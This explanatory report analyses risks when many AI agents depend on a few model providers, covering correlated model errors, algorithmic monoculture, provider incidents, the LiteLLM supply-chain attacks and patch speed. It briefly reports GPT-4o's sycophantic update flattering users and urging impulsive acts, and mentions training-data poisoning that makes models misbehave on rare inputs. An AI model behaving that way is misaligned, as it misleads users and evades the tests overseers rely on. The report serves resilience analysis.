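Several studies have found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. On Helm, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' wrong answers about 5.5 percentage points more often, a larger effect than that of sharing a company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

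A comparison of models' mistakes has to account for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If two such models actually match on 91 percent, they have 9 of the 18 possible points of extra agreement, and score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this score by also counting which wrong answer each model favoured and how strongly. Question difficulty explained little of the trend.

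In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had more recent models pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying the formula for shared errors to their data, assuming the models in each group are equally accurate.

| Models | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Two models both wrong, if independent | Two models both wrong, with this correlation |
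|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

The best models had the most strongly correlated errors, even though they came from three different companies. But any two of them were wrong together less than a third as often as two of the small models were. Better models make fewer shared mistakes, but a larger proportion of their mistakes is shared. A shop benefits from the drop in shared mistakes. For the ecosystem, the larger shared proportion also matters, because the remaining mistakes are the ones most likely to affect many agents at once.

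Adding weaker models to a group makes it more diverse but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent models to being equivalent to 3.8. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, while the three best models on their own reached 93.3 percent.

Faulty answer keys may explain part of the trend. If a key marks a right answer as wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. If 3 percent of the labels in a test like this are wrong, two models that score 92 percent would have a measured error correlation of about 0.3 even if their real errors were entirely independent. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of faulty labels by flipping up to 10 percent of them at random, which hardly changed the correlation. But the models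 in that test were right only 63 percent of the time, so faulty labels made up a small part of their apparent errors.

Tests of computer code are less exposed to this problem, because a program's output can be compared with that of a working reference. They also show the opposite pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures. Even so, combining five programs by majority vote achieved only 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports another exception. Across 62 tasks, the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had almost unrelated errors (a correlation of 0.12), while the correlation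 among a group of weaker models averaged 0.90.

More capable models are therefore probably more alike on questions with a fixed set of answers, but nobody has established this for the long, open-ended tasks that agents carry out.

### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

Long before language models, software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions outvote any faulty one. This works very well if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by having 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, without communicating with each other. On a million random test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers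 had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the task, especially certain geometric calculations.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using coding agents from several companies with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle.

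Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed 387 cases on average, while groups of three that decided by majority failed 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 cases, and the worst group failed 419. Majority voting removed most of the errors that only one program made, but mistakes that several programs shared got through.

Companies that build language models have more in common than the programmers of 1986 did. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), they train on overlapping public text, sometimes start from the same base models and test their products on the same benchmarks. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed that systems that share such components tend to fail the same people. They measured this by dividing the rate at which all systems failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. Sharing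 training data reliably raised this ratio on three datasets.

The researchers were surprised to find that building on the same foundation model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Systems failed the same people more often when developers trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model. Two agents that run on one provider's model may therefore make different mistakes if their builders adapt it differently. But most builders who rent a model adapt it mainly through prompts, and Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompt had almost no effect on which tests a program failed.

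Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, explain mathematically why shared data can be so damaging. Some errors come from randomness in training, and retraining with different random choices can produce a model that avoids them. Others occur because the data contain no example of some group, and retraining on the same data cannot fix those. If one person in 1,000 belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of missing it entirely, and every model trained on that sample may then fail the group's members. With a sample of 3,000 people, the chance falls to 5 percent.

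Models from different companies can also share weaknesses. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that some inputs designed to fool one model also fool others, and that harmful material planted in widely used training data can affect several models. When an attack transfers, a small market share gives a provider little protection, because an attack aimed at the largest provider may also work on smaller ones.

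### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Sharing an algorithm can reduce the quality of decisions even without attacks or unusual events. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm's ranking can come from its own recruiter or from a more accurate algorithm that both firms can use.

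Suppose there are three candidates and one is far better than the others. Each recruiter ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and third 15 percent, and the recruiters make mistakes independently of one another. An algorithm ranks her first 80 percent of the time, second 10 percent and third 10 percent.

| Lists the firms use | First firm gets her | Second firm gets her | Either firm gets her |
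|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 47% | 47% | 93% |
| First uses the algorithm, second its recruiter | 53% | 43% | 96% |
| Both use the algorithm | 45% | 45% | 90% |

Either firm may choose first, so "first" and "second" are only names here. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than before. If the algorithm fails to rank the best candidate first, a second firm with the same list finds her only half the time, while a recruiter with an independent list would find her 78 percent of the time. In this example, the advantage of independence disappears if the algorithm ranks her first more than about 87 percent of the time.

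The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent lists disagree about who is best, the top name on either list must on average be better than the second name on that list. Second, a firm that chooses second must be better off when its rival used a less accurate list. If both hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them collectively worse off.

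Hedden and Raghavan (2026) partly defend shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They reject the most common objection, that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job, because if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whichever algorithms firms use. They also reject the objection that a single algorithm leaves people too little control over their prospects. In some settings, they argue, it makes self-improvement easier and gives less advantage to applicants who can afford to game several systems at once.

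Hedden and Raghavan accept that diverse algorithms can bring more information to a decision, as in the example above, but point out that a single system could combine them all. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of everyone's estimates hired the best people, followed closely by firms with separate estimates. Firms that shared one ordinary estimate did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a combined system would be practical, because someone would have to pay to collect all the data the separate firms use. They also argue that competition limits the harm, since a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

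Kim and colleagues tested some of these ideas with real résumés and 20 language models. When 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed their top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3 percent would have got none. Some of the applicants the models rejected may have been unsuitable. Firms made their best hires when they used the latest model from each company. Those models had more correlated errors than a random selection of models, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

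### What carries over to agents

The hiring paradox depends on scarcity, because two firms cannot hire the same person. Agents are in a similar position when they compete for hotel rooms or trade shares. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that language models asked separately for trading signals still agreed. Refund agents at different shops don't compete this way, so if each shop picks the most accurate model for its own customers, total wrong refunds are as low as the available models allow.

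The objection that Hedden and Raghavan reject does apply to refunds, however, because the number of refunds isn't fixed. Suppose five shops each wrongly refuse a tenth of honest claims, and some customers have an honest claim at every shop. If the shops' agents make identical errors, one in ten of these customers loses all five claims. If the errors are independent, one in 100,000 does. The number of wrong refusals is the same on average, but identical errors all fall on the same people. With different providers, the result would be somewhere between these extremes, and the correlations measured so far suggest that the errors could be far from independent.

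The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared ranking can limit exploration. If it keeps favouring familiar candidates, no one finds out that it has underrated the others. Similarly, if purchasing agents all rank a new supplier low because it has no track record, it never gets the orders it needs to build one.

Combining many systems is easier with language models than with hiring algorithms, because a gateway can send one request to several models. But combining models helps less when they share errors. On the Colombian law questions, at least one of 15 models was right 98.4 percent of the time, but their majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time. The best single model did better than the vote, at 90.5 percent. Also, if every agent relied on the same combined system, an outage of that system would stop them all.

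## What if a dominant provider is running but wrong or compromised?

Some of a model's mistakes come from its training, but a provider can also introduce new ones later. An update may change how the model behaves, a faulty server may garble answers, or an intruder may tamper with the software, while the service still answers every request promptly.

If the shop's model provider has an outage, every request fails and the agent's software detects this within minutes. Refunds wait in a queue until service returns and the agent can process them. The shop may have lost some sales, but little else has changed.

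Suppose a faulty update makes the model refuse some honest claims. Uptime monitors show nothing unusual. A customer will probably notice first but can't tell whether the shop's policy, its agent or the model is to blame. Weeks may pass before anyone connects the complaints, while the agent keeps sending out wrong refusals at full speed. Undoing the update prevents new errors but doesn't correct old ones, so someone has to search the records for customers who are owed money. If an intruder has copied the shop's customer data, fixing the system can't undo the theft. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, which would at least establish what went wrong.

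### How harm builds up

The harm from an integrity failure is roughly

harm = *s* × *h* × *T*

where *s* is the share of agents' work that the fault affects, *h* is the number of harmful actions per day if it affected all of them, and *T* is the number of days until someone detects it. Strictly, *T* should run until the harmful actions stop, because engineers still have to find the cause and repair it.

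Suppose agents decide 100,000 refund claims a day, and the fault makes a model get 2 percent of its claims wrong, so *h* is 2,000. If the provider has half the market and detection takes ten days, the fault causes 0.5 × 2,000 × 10 = 10,000 wrong decisions. A provider with a tenth of the market would cause as many wrong decisions if its fault went undetected for 50 days.

Large providers may detect faults sooner because they have more users to report them. Suppose shops report one wrong decision in 100, and a provider's engineers start investigating after 50 reports. The fault causes 5,000 wrong decisions before anyone investigates, whatever the provider's size. A provider with half the market, making 1,000 wrong decisions a day, reaches that number in 5 days, while one with a tenth of the market, making 200 a day, takes 25. If the repair takes two more days, the totals are 7,000 wrong decisions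 at the large provider and 5,400 at the small one.

Over a year, there are far fewer wrong decisions in the concentrated market, because it has fewer providers that can introduce a fault. If every provider has one such fault a year, there are 19,000 wrong decisions in the market with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and 54,000 in the market with ten equal providers. But this assumes that users recognise the fault and that engineers can tell their reports from ordinary complaints.

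### Faults at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

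The rollout was complete by the next day, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, three days after the rollout began, the company could see a problem with the model's behavior. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

Before the launch, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A larger trial might not have helped, since people tend to enjoy being flattered. Once the update reached everyone, usage data and feedback exposed the problem within two days.

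Anthropic took much longer to find faults that affected fewer requests. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which it published in September 2025, describes three overlapping bugs. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change to the distribution of traffic on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16 percent for an hour on 31 August. A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third, from about the same time, sometimes made the model discard the most likely next word.

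Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic struggled to distinguish their reports from normal variation and did not investigate until late August. It deployed a fix for the misrouting on 4 September, 30 days after the bug began, and undid the last suspect change on 12 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of its public notices, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. The company's tests had missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

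The formula helps explain why such a small fault lasted so long. If traffic was steady, the first 24 days of misrouting affected as many requests as misrouting every request for about four and a half hours would have. The next six days affected at most as many as 23 hours of full misrouting would have. Complaints spiked when the affected share grew, but even then Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change it had just made.

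Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds had far less trouble. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI, and the other two bugs affected neither. A customer who sent the same questions through Anthropic and Google might have noticed the difference without using a second company's model. But the variety of platforms also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and the bugs produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which looked like random deterioration.

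In its postmortem, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests. Seven months later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more problems, this time in its coding agent Claude Code, its software kit for building agents and its Cowork product:

- On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make Claude Code faster. It reversed this decision on 7 April because users preferred better answers.
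- On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. A bug deleted it at every later turn, so the agent carried on working while losing track of why it had made its choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which reduced the quality of the code. It removed the instruction four days later, after a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop.

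The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause, partly because two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. As in 2025, users' reports led to the repairs. This supports the view that a provider benefits from having many users, but it also suggests that a large engineering staff may not catch such bugs on its own. Anthropic's API was unaffected, so agents that called it through their own code did not lose quality.

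### Two attacks through one gateway

Unlike someone who introduces a bug by accident, an intruder has a reason to keep the fault hidden. In 2026, attackers twice put malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to more than a hundred models. Such a gateway makes it easier to avoid relying on a single model provider, but it can become a hub itself. It may also hold a firm's access keys for every provider it uses, so one theft can expose them all.

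The March attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy and always fetched its latest version. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), reports that all the build steps shared one environment, which also contained the passwords for publishing releases. The attackers evidently took these passwords and, on 24 March, uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the registry from which most Python developers get their libraries. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from any machine that installed it.

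A mistake by the attackers exposed the malicious version of LiteLLM. At the research company FutureSearch, a plugin in the code editor Cursor depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the new version automatically. The malicious code then kept starting copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without this mistake, the code might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

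Accounts of the exposure differ. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the first user report came 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine came at 2 hours and 32 minutes, after more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The two counts imply similar rates, about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute, so the totals differ mainly because they are based on different estimates of how long the versions were available. Neither count gives the number of victims, because automated systems may download the same library many times.

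PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations took the newest version automatically. The rest specified an older version and avoided the malicious code. Users of the company's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway, also avoided it because the image specified its versions. Many developers were unprotected without knowing it. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88 percent of them allowed versions containing the malicious code.

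LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, separated the steps and began signing its Docker images so that customers could verify where they came from. It published a clean version on 30 March. But in May it accidentally made public a file containing the master key for an internal tool that runs AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file from the public repository but did not cancel the key (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). In October an attacker used the key to reach the company's tools and then stole three access tokens for its code repositories (Wang, 2026, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*).

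On 21 October, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a malicious version. The signature did not protect users because it confirms only that a release came from the official system. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that the version stayed on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes. This time the official Docker images were also infected, and they stayed available for almost an hour longer. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.

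| Failure | Extent | Time to detection | Time to repair or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Service with 500 million weekly users | 3 days | 5 days |
| Misrouted Claude requests, August 2025 | 0.8 to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | About 3 weeks | 30 days |
| Claude Code reasoning bug, March 2026 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | Over a week to find the cause | 15 days |
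| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 to 50% of new installations | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | No figure | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI |

The LiteLLM attacks were the shortest of these failures, but removing the malicious versions did not end the harm. A stolen key works until its owner cancels it, so LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the March versions to replace every password and key on the machine. Mercor, an AI recruiting startup, was the first organisation to confirm a breach from the March attack. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). Fortune (2026) suggested that the case could be an early sign of a wave of extortion. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*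 (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from 2,500 organisations. In the October attack, thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload to see which AI models the accounts could use.

For stolen keys, then, *T* in the formula has to run until the last victim replaces the last key.

LiteLLM is a small company with a very popular product, so its troubles don't show that large companies are careless. But a large company's library can also be compromised. In November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a library for building agents, appeared on PyPI. They stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and other developer services whenever Python started (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*).

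An attack in the fragmented market for agent skills involved many more downloads. Skills are small add-ons that teach an agent to do a particular task. Attackers copied existing skills and later added code to the copies to steal credentials. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. Some of those downloads may have come before the attackers added the harmful code, but the total is more than ten times the highest count for LiteLLM in March. Having many suppliers didn't keep the attack small, because the attackers could publish under many names and users had little way to tell the copies from the originals.

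### Spreading work is different from voting

A firm can limit the damage from an integrity failure by using several providers, but the benefit depends heavily on how it uses them. Suppose each of three providers has a 1 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others. If the firm gives all its work to one provider, there is a 1 percent chance that all of it is exposed. If the firm divides the work equally among the three, the chance that some of it is exposed rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97 percent. The expected share exposed is still 1 percent, because each compromise reaches only a third of the work. The chance that all of it is exposed falls to one in a million.

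Alternatively, the firm can send every task to all three providers and accept an answer only if at least two agree. A wrong result now requires at least two compromised providers that return the same wrong answer, and the chance of this is at most

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298 percent

That is about 34 times lower than with a single provider. But a majority requires at least two working providers. The table also assumes that each provider is down 1 percent of the time, and it treats outages and compromises separately.

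| How the firm uses the providers | Wrong result | No result because of outages | A task's data reach a compromised provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider only | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| One provider, with two backups | 1% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| At least two of three must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.97% |
| All three must agree | 0.0001% | 2.97% | 2.97% |

Backups remove nearly all the downtime but do nothing about wrong results, since a faulty provider that keeps answering never triggers the switch to a backup. Majority voting reduces both problems, although it leaves the firm without a result about 300 times as often as backups do. Requiring all three providers to agree eliminates almost all wrong results, but an outage at any one of them stops the work.

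Voting also makes leaks more likely, because every provider sees every task. A hospital that fears a leak of patient records more than an occasional wrong answer should therefore send each record to as few providers as possible.

These figures assume that the providers fail independently. If a tenth of each provider's risk comes from events that compromise all three, the chance of a wrong majority rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.12 percent, and mistakes that the models share would raise it further. A gateway like LiteLLM is one possible common cause. If all three providers' answers pass through it, an intruder who controls the gateway can replace them all before anyone counts the votes.

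Voting also triples the number of model calls, and it suits some tasks better than others. Three models can easily vote on whether to approve a refund. But if each model writes a program, all three programs may differ and still be correct, so the firm has to compare what the programs do.

### Finding something to compare with

Even without voting, provider diversity can also help reveal a fault. A shop whose agent starts refusing more claims can ask whether other shops see the same increase. If those shops use other providers and see nothing unusual, the shop has reason to suspect its own provider. If they all use the same provider, a fault there raises refusals at every shop, and the shops may mistake it for a rise in dishonest claims.

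A dominant provider can compare an update with the old version by releasing it first to a small group, such as 1 percent of users for a week, which also keeps any harm small. Anthropic promised more gradual rollouts after the Claude Code problems. But a small trial works only if the provider measures the right thing and has enough data to see a difference. Anthropic's misrouting bug affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests for more than three weeks without a diagnosis, and OpenAI's trial group preferred the faulty model.

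Few customers could do this checking themselves. A shop might run 1,000 test claims with known answers every day, but a fault in 0.8 percent of requests would affect only about eight, and most of those might still come out right. The provider handles millions of requests and can find such a fault much more easily, but customers have to trust it to look and to tell them what it finds.

Customers have more control over libraries, because they can delay an update. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which a system ignores any version published in the last few days. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. It would also delay urgent security fixes unless the customer made an exception for them, and somebody still has to examine new versions during the wait. PyPI relies partly on outside researchers to scan them, but in March a company that had installed LiteLLM gave the warning.

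Tampered training data could be harder to handle than any of these cases. Someone who plants misleading material in a model's training data might make the model misbehave only on rare inputs that ordinary tests don't include, so detection could take months or years. Restoring the previous version would not help if it had learned from the same material, and training a clean model takes far longer than replacing a library. A large provider can afford to screen its data more thoroughly, but if its screening fails, every agent that uses the model inherits the problem. Comparing the model with a rival's would help only if the rival's had not been trained on the same material.

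## Do security fixes reach users faster when a few providers supply everyone?

Trout and colleagues warn that a defect at one of the three largest model providers spreads to the agents that depend on that provider. A fix can spread just as widely, but how quickly it does so depends on who has to install it.

Suppose a researcher discovers that the connector between the shop's refund agent and its order database lets strangers read customers' orders. The researcher reports the flaw, and the connector's developer releases a fixed version. If the connector runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can update it there and protect every shop at once, but if each shop runs its own copy, a shop stays vulnerable until it updates. Patch propagation is the spread of a fix from its release to the systems that need it.

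Counting from the day the flaw becomes known,

average exposure = time to produce the fix + average time to install it

Suppose a central service needs 10 days to produce a fix and then installs it for everyone at once. All its users are exposed for 10 days. Now suppose a supplier in a fragmented field has a fix ready in 3 days, but its users must install it themselves, and half of those still unprotected do so every 30 days. The share of users without the fix *t* days after its release is then 2^(−*t*/30), and the average wait is 30 / ln 2, or about 43 days. Adding the 3 days before release makes the average exposure about 46 days. On day 10, when all users of the central service are safe, 85 percent of this supplier's users are still exposed. On day 100, 11 percent still are.

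The result depends mostly on the half-life. *The Attack of the Clones* (Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) reviews two older studies that estimated half-lives. One estimated 6.3 days for a 2002 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, and the other estimated 20 to 30 days for flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet. A third study found that 80 percent of Windows Update users received a fix within 24 hours. The table shows the example at each of these speeds, assuming that the remaining users follow at the same rate.

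| How users get the fix | Days to produce it | Average days to install it | Average exposure in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central service installs it for everyone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Users install it, half-life 30 days | 3 | 43 | 46 |
| Users install it, half-life 20 days | 3 | 29 | 32 |
| Users install it, half-life 6.3 days | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Automatic updates, 80 percent within 24 hours | 3 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

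The fragmented field does better than the central service if the half-life is below about 5 days. But a half-life understates exposure because some users never update. If 5 percent never install the fix, average exposure over the first year rises from 46 to about 62 days. Researchers often keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, so most attackers learn of it only on release day. Installation time then matters most, which increases the central service's advantage.

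A flaw at a small supplier exposes fewer agents than a flaw at a large one. A flaw at a provider with half the market exposes half of all agents for 10 days, while a flaw at one of ten equal suppliers exposes a tenth of them for an average of 46 days. Averaged over all agents, that is 5 days of exposure in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so the two flaws are about equally bad. However, ten suppliers have more flaws between them. If every supplier has one flaw a year, the average agent is exposed for 10 days a year in a market of central services and 46 days a year in the fragmented one.

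### How quickly people install fixes

Nappa and colleagues measured the installation of fixes directly, using reports from Symantec's security software on 8.4 million Windows computers. They followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular programs from 2008 to 2012 and estimated what share of vulnerable computers still lacked a fixed version after a given number of days. Suppliers were usually prompt, and for 77 percent of the vulnerabilities, computers began receiving a fix within a week before or after the flaw became public. Most of the delay came after the first computers had received the fix.

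| Program | Versions with automatic updates | Days until half of computers had the fix | Days until 90 percent had it | Updates that reached 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 100% | 15 | 246 | 93% |
| Firefox | 2.7% | 36 | 179 | 39% |
| Word | 37.4% | 79 | 799 | 50% |
| Adobe Reader | 12.3% | 188 | 219 | 13% |
| Flash Player | 14.9% | 247 | 689 | 5% |
| Wireshark | 0% | never | never | 0% |

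The number of days for each level is the median among updates that reached that level. Firefox seems to reach 90 percent sooner than Chrome only because most Firefox updates never reached 90 percent and are left out.

Automatic updating sped up fixes in every program where the researchers could compare it with manual updating. Across all ten programs, fixes reached half of the computers in 27 days with silent updates and 41 days without them. Expertise also helped, as people whose computers had security analysis software took 18 days, compared with 45 for users in general.

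Having a dominant supplier did not guarantee that fixes reached users quickly. For a typical update, Adobe's Flash and Reader each had about a million vulnerable computers in the sample, twice as many as Chrome, yet their fixes were among the slowest to reach half of those computers. Adobe could write one fix for everybody, but for most of the period it relied on users to install it.

Nappa and colleagues found that even Chrome's security fixes took 447 days to reach 95 percent of computers. An earlier study had found that 97 percent of active copies of Chrome were up to date within 21 days. The results differ mainly because Nappa and colleagues also counted copies that people had installed but rarely used. Such copies can be dangerous because an attacker may be able to open an old program that its owner has forgotten. A connector that a developer tried once and left on an agent's computer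 could pose a similar risk.

The researchers found release dates for attack code against 54 of the vulnerabilities. When the code appeared, typically at least 86 percent of the vulnerable computers were still unprotected.

### When several products share the same flaw

Small suppliers often build on the same libraries, so one flaw may need a fix from each of them. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code that two programs shared. The two fixes came out on the same day in only 7 cases. The median gap between fixes was 11 days and the longest was 118.

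When two programs share a flaw, fixing one first can put users of the other in more danger, because attackers can compare the fixed program's old and new versions to find the flaw. A flaw in Flash also affected Adobe Reader, which contained a copy of the Flash code. Reader's fix came six days after Flash's, although the same company made both. In the fragmented field above, a supplier that releases its fix 11 days after the first supplier leaves its users exposed for an average of 57 days, and for most of that time attackers can learn about the flaw from the first fix.

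Nappa and colleagues recommend that suppliers distribute fixes through one or a few shared channels. Software would still come from many suppliers, and the Windows Update figure suggests that they could deliver fixes faster this way than a central service could. But an intruder who controlled a shared channel could send malicious code to everyone who used it, as the attackers behind the LiteLLM releases did on a smaller scale.

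### Large customers are slower

Geer and colleagues use Kenna Security and Cyentia Institute data on 300 firms to support their claim that large organisations patch more slowly. For flaws not yet known to have been exploited, the table shows how much longer firms with more than 5,000 employees took to patch than firms with up to 500.

| Share of flaws patched | Extra time at large firms |
|---|---|
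| 25% | 9 days |
| 50% | 47 days |
| 75% | 157 days |

All firms patched faster when attackers were already exploiting a flaw, but the large ones were still the slowest.

These firms were installing patches on their own systems, so the data describe large customers, not large suppliers. A big bank may take months to update its computers whether it buys software from one company or ten. If it rents a hosted model, it has no model software to patch, so its slowness matters less.

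The data still give a reason to doubt that hosted services are always quick to patch. A company that hosts models has to patch the operating systems and libraries on its many servers. If it is as slow as other large organisations, the 10 days in the example is too optimistic. How fast it writes fixes for its own software also depends on its incentives.

A dominant supplier's fixes can still reach users slowly if customers have to install them. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 exploited a flaw in Windows and hit some 200,000 devices in more than a hundred countries, according to Geer and colleagues. Microsoft had released a fix for supported versions two months earlier.

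### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model is similar to the central service in the example. The provider can replace the model, change its instructions or block a known attack before it reaches the model, all without customers having to install anything.

Finding and repairing the problem takes longer, and there seem to be no published statistics on how quickly model providers fix security flaws. Counted from when each problem began, the sycophantic GPT-4o update took 5 days to repair, the Claude Code reasoning bug took 15, and the misrouting of Claude requests took 30. None was a security flaw, but they suggest that 10 days is a reasonable guess for how long repairing one would take.

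The developer of an open model can't recall or change copies people have already downloaded. If someone finds a prompt that reliably makes the model leak data, the developer can train and release a better version, but everyone running the old one has to download the replacement and test their agents on it. The attack keeps working on any copy that hasn't been replaced. *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, points out that self-hosted models also lack the central monitoring and abuse prevention of hosted services.

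An operator who controls updates can keep a model they are happy with indefinitely, and a provider can't suddenly make it worse. A business can also rent an open model from a host that updates it, and so receive fixes with much of the speed of a closed service.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly operators replace flawed models, but there is evidence about the software that runs them. Ollama is a popular program for running open models on one's own machines. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reported in February that roughly 1,000 of 12,269 Ollama servers reachable from the internet (about 8 percent) were still vulnerable to a 2024 flaw that gives an attacker full control of the machine. The share may be much higher among servers that were already running when the fix came out, since many of the 12,269 probably started later with a safe version. On the other hand,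 owners who leave a server open to the internet are probably more careless than most, so the share among all Ollama servers may be lower.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) probed exposed Ollama servers daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for *Ollama in the Wild*. They found old versions throughout the year, while the number of exposed servers grew. The servers were heavily concentrated, with many on the networks of cloud and hosting companies. These companies could therefore reach many careless owners at once by warning them or blocking outside access.

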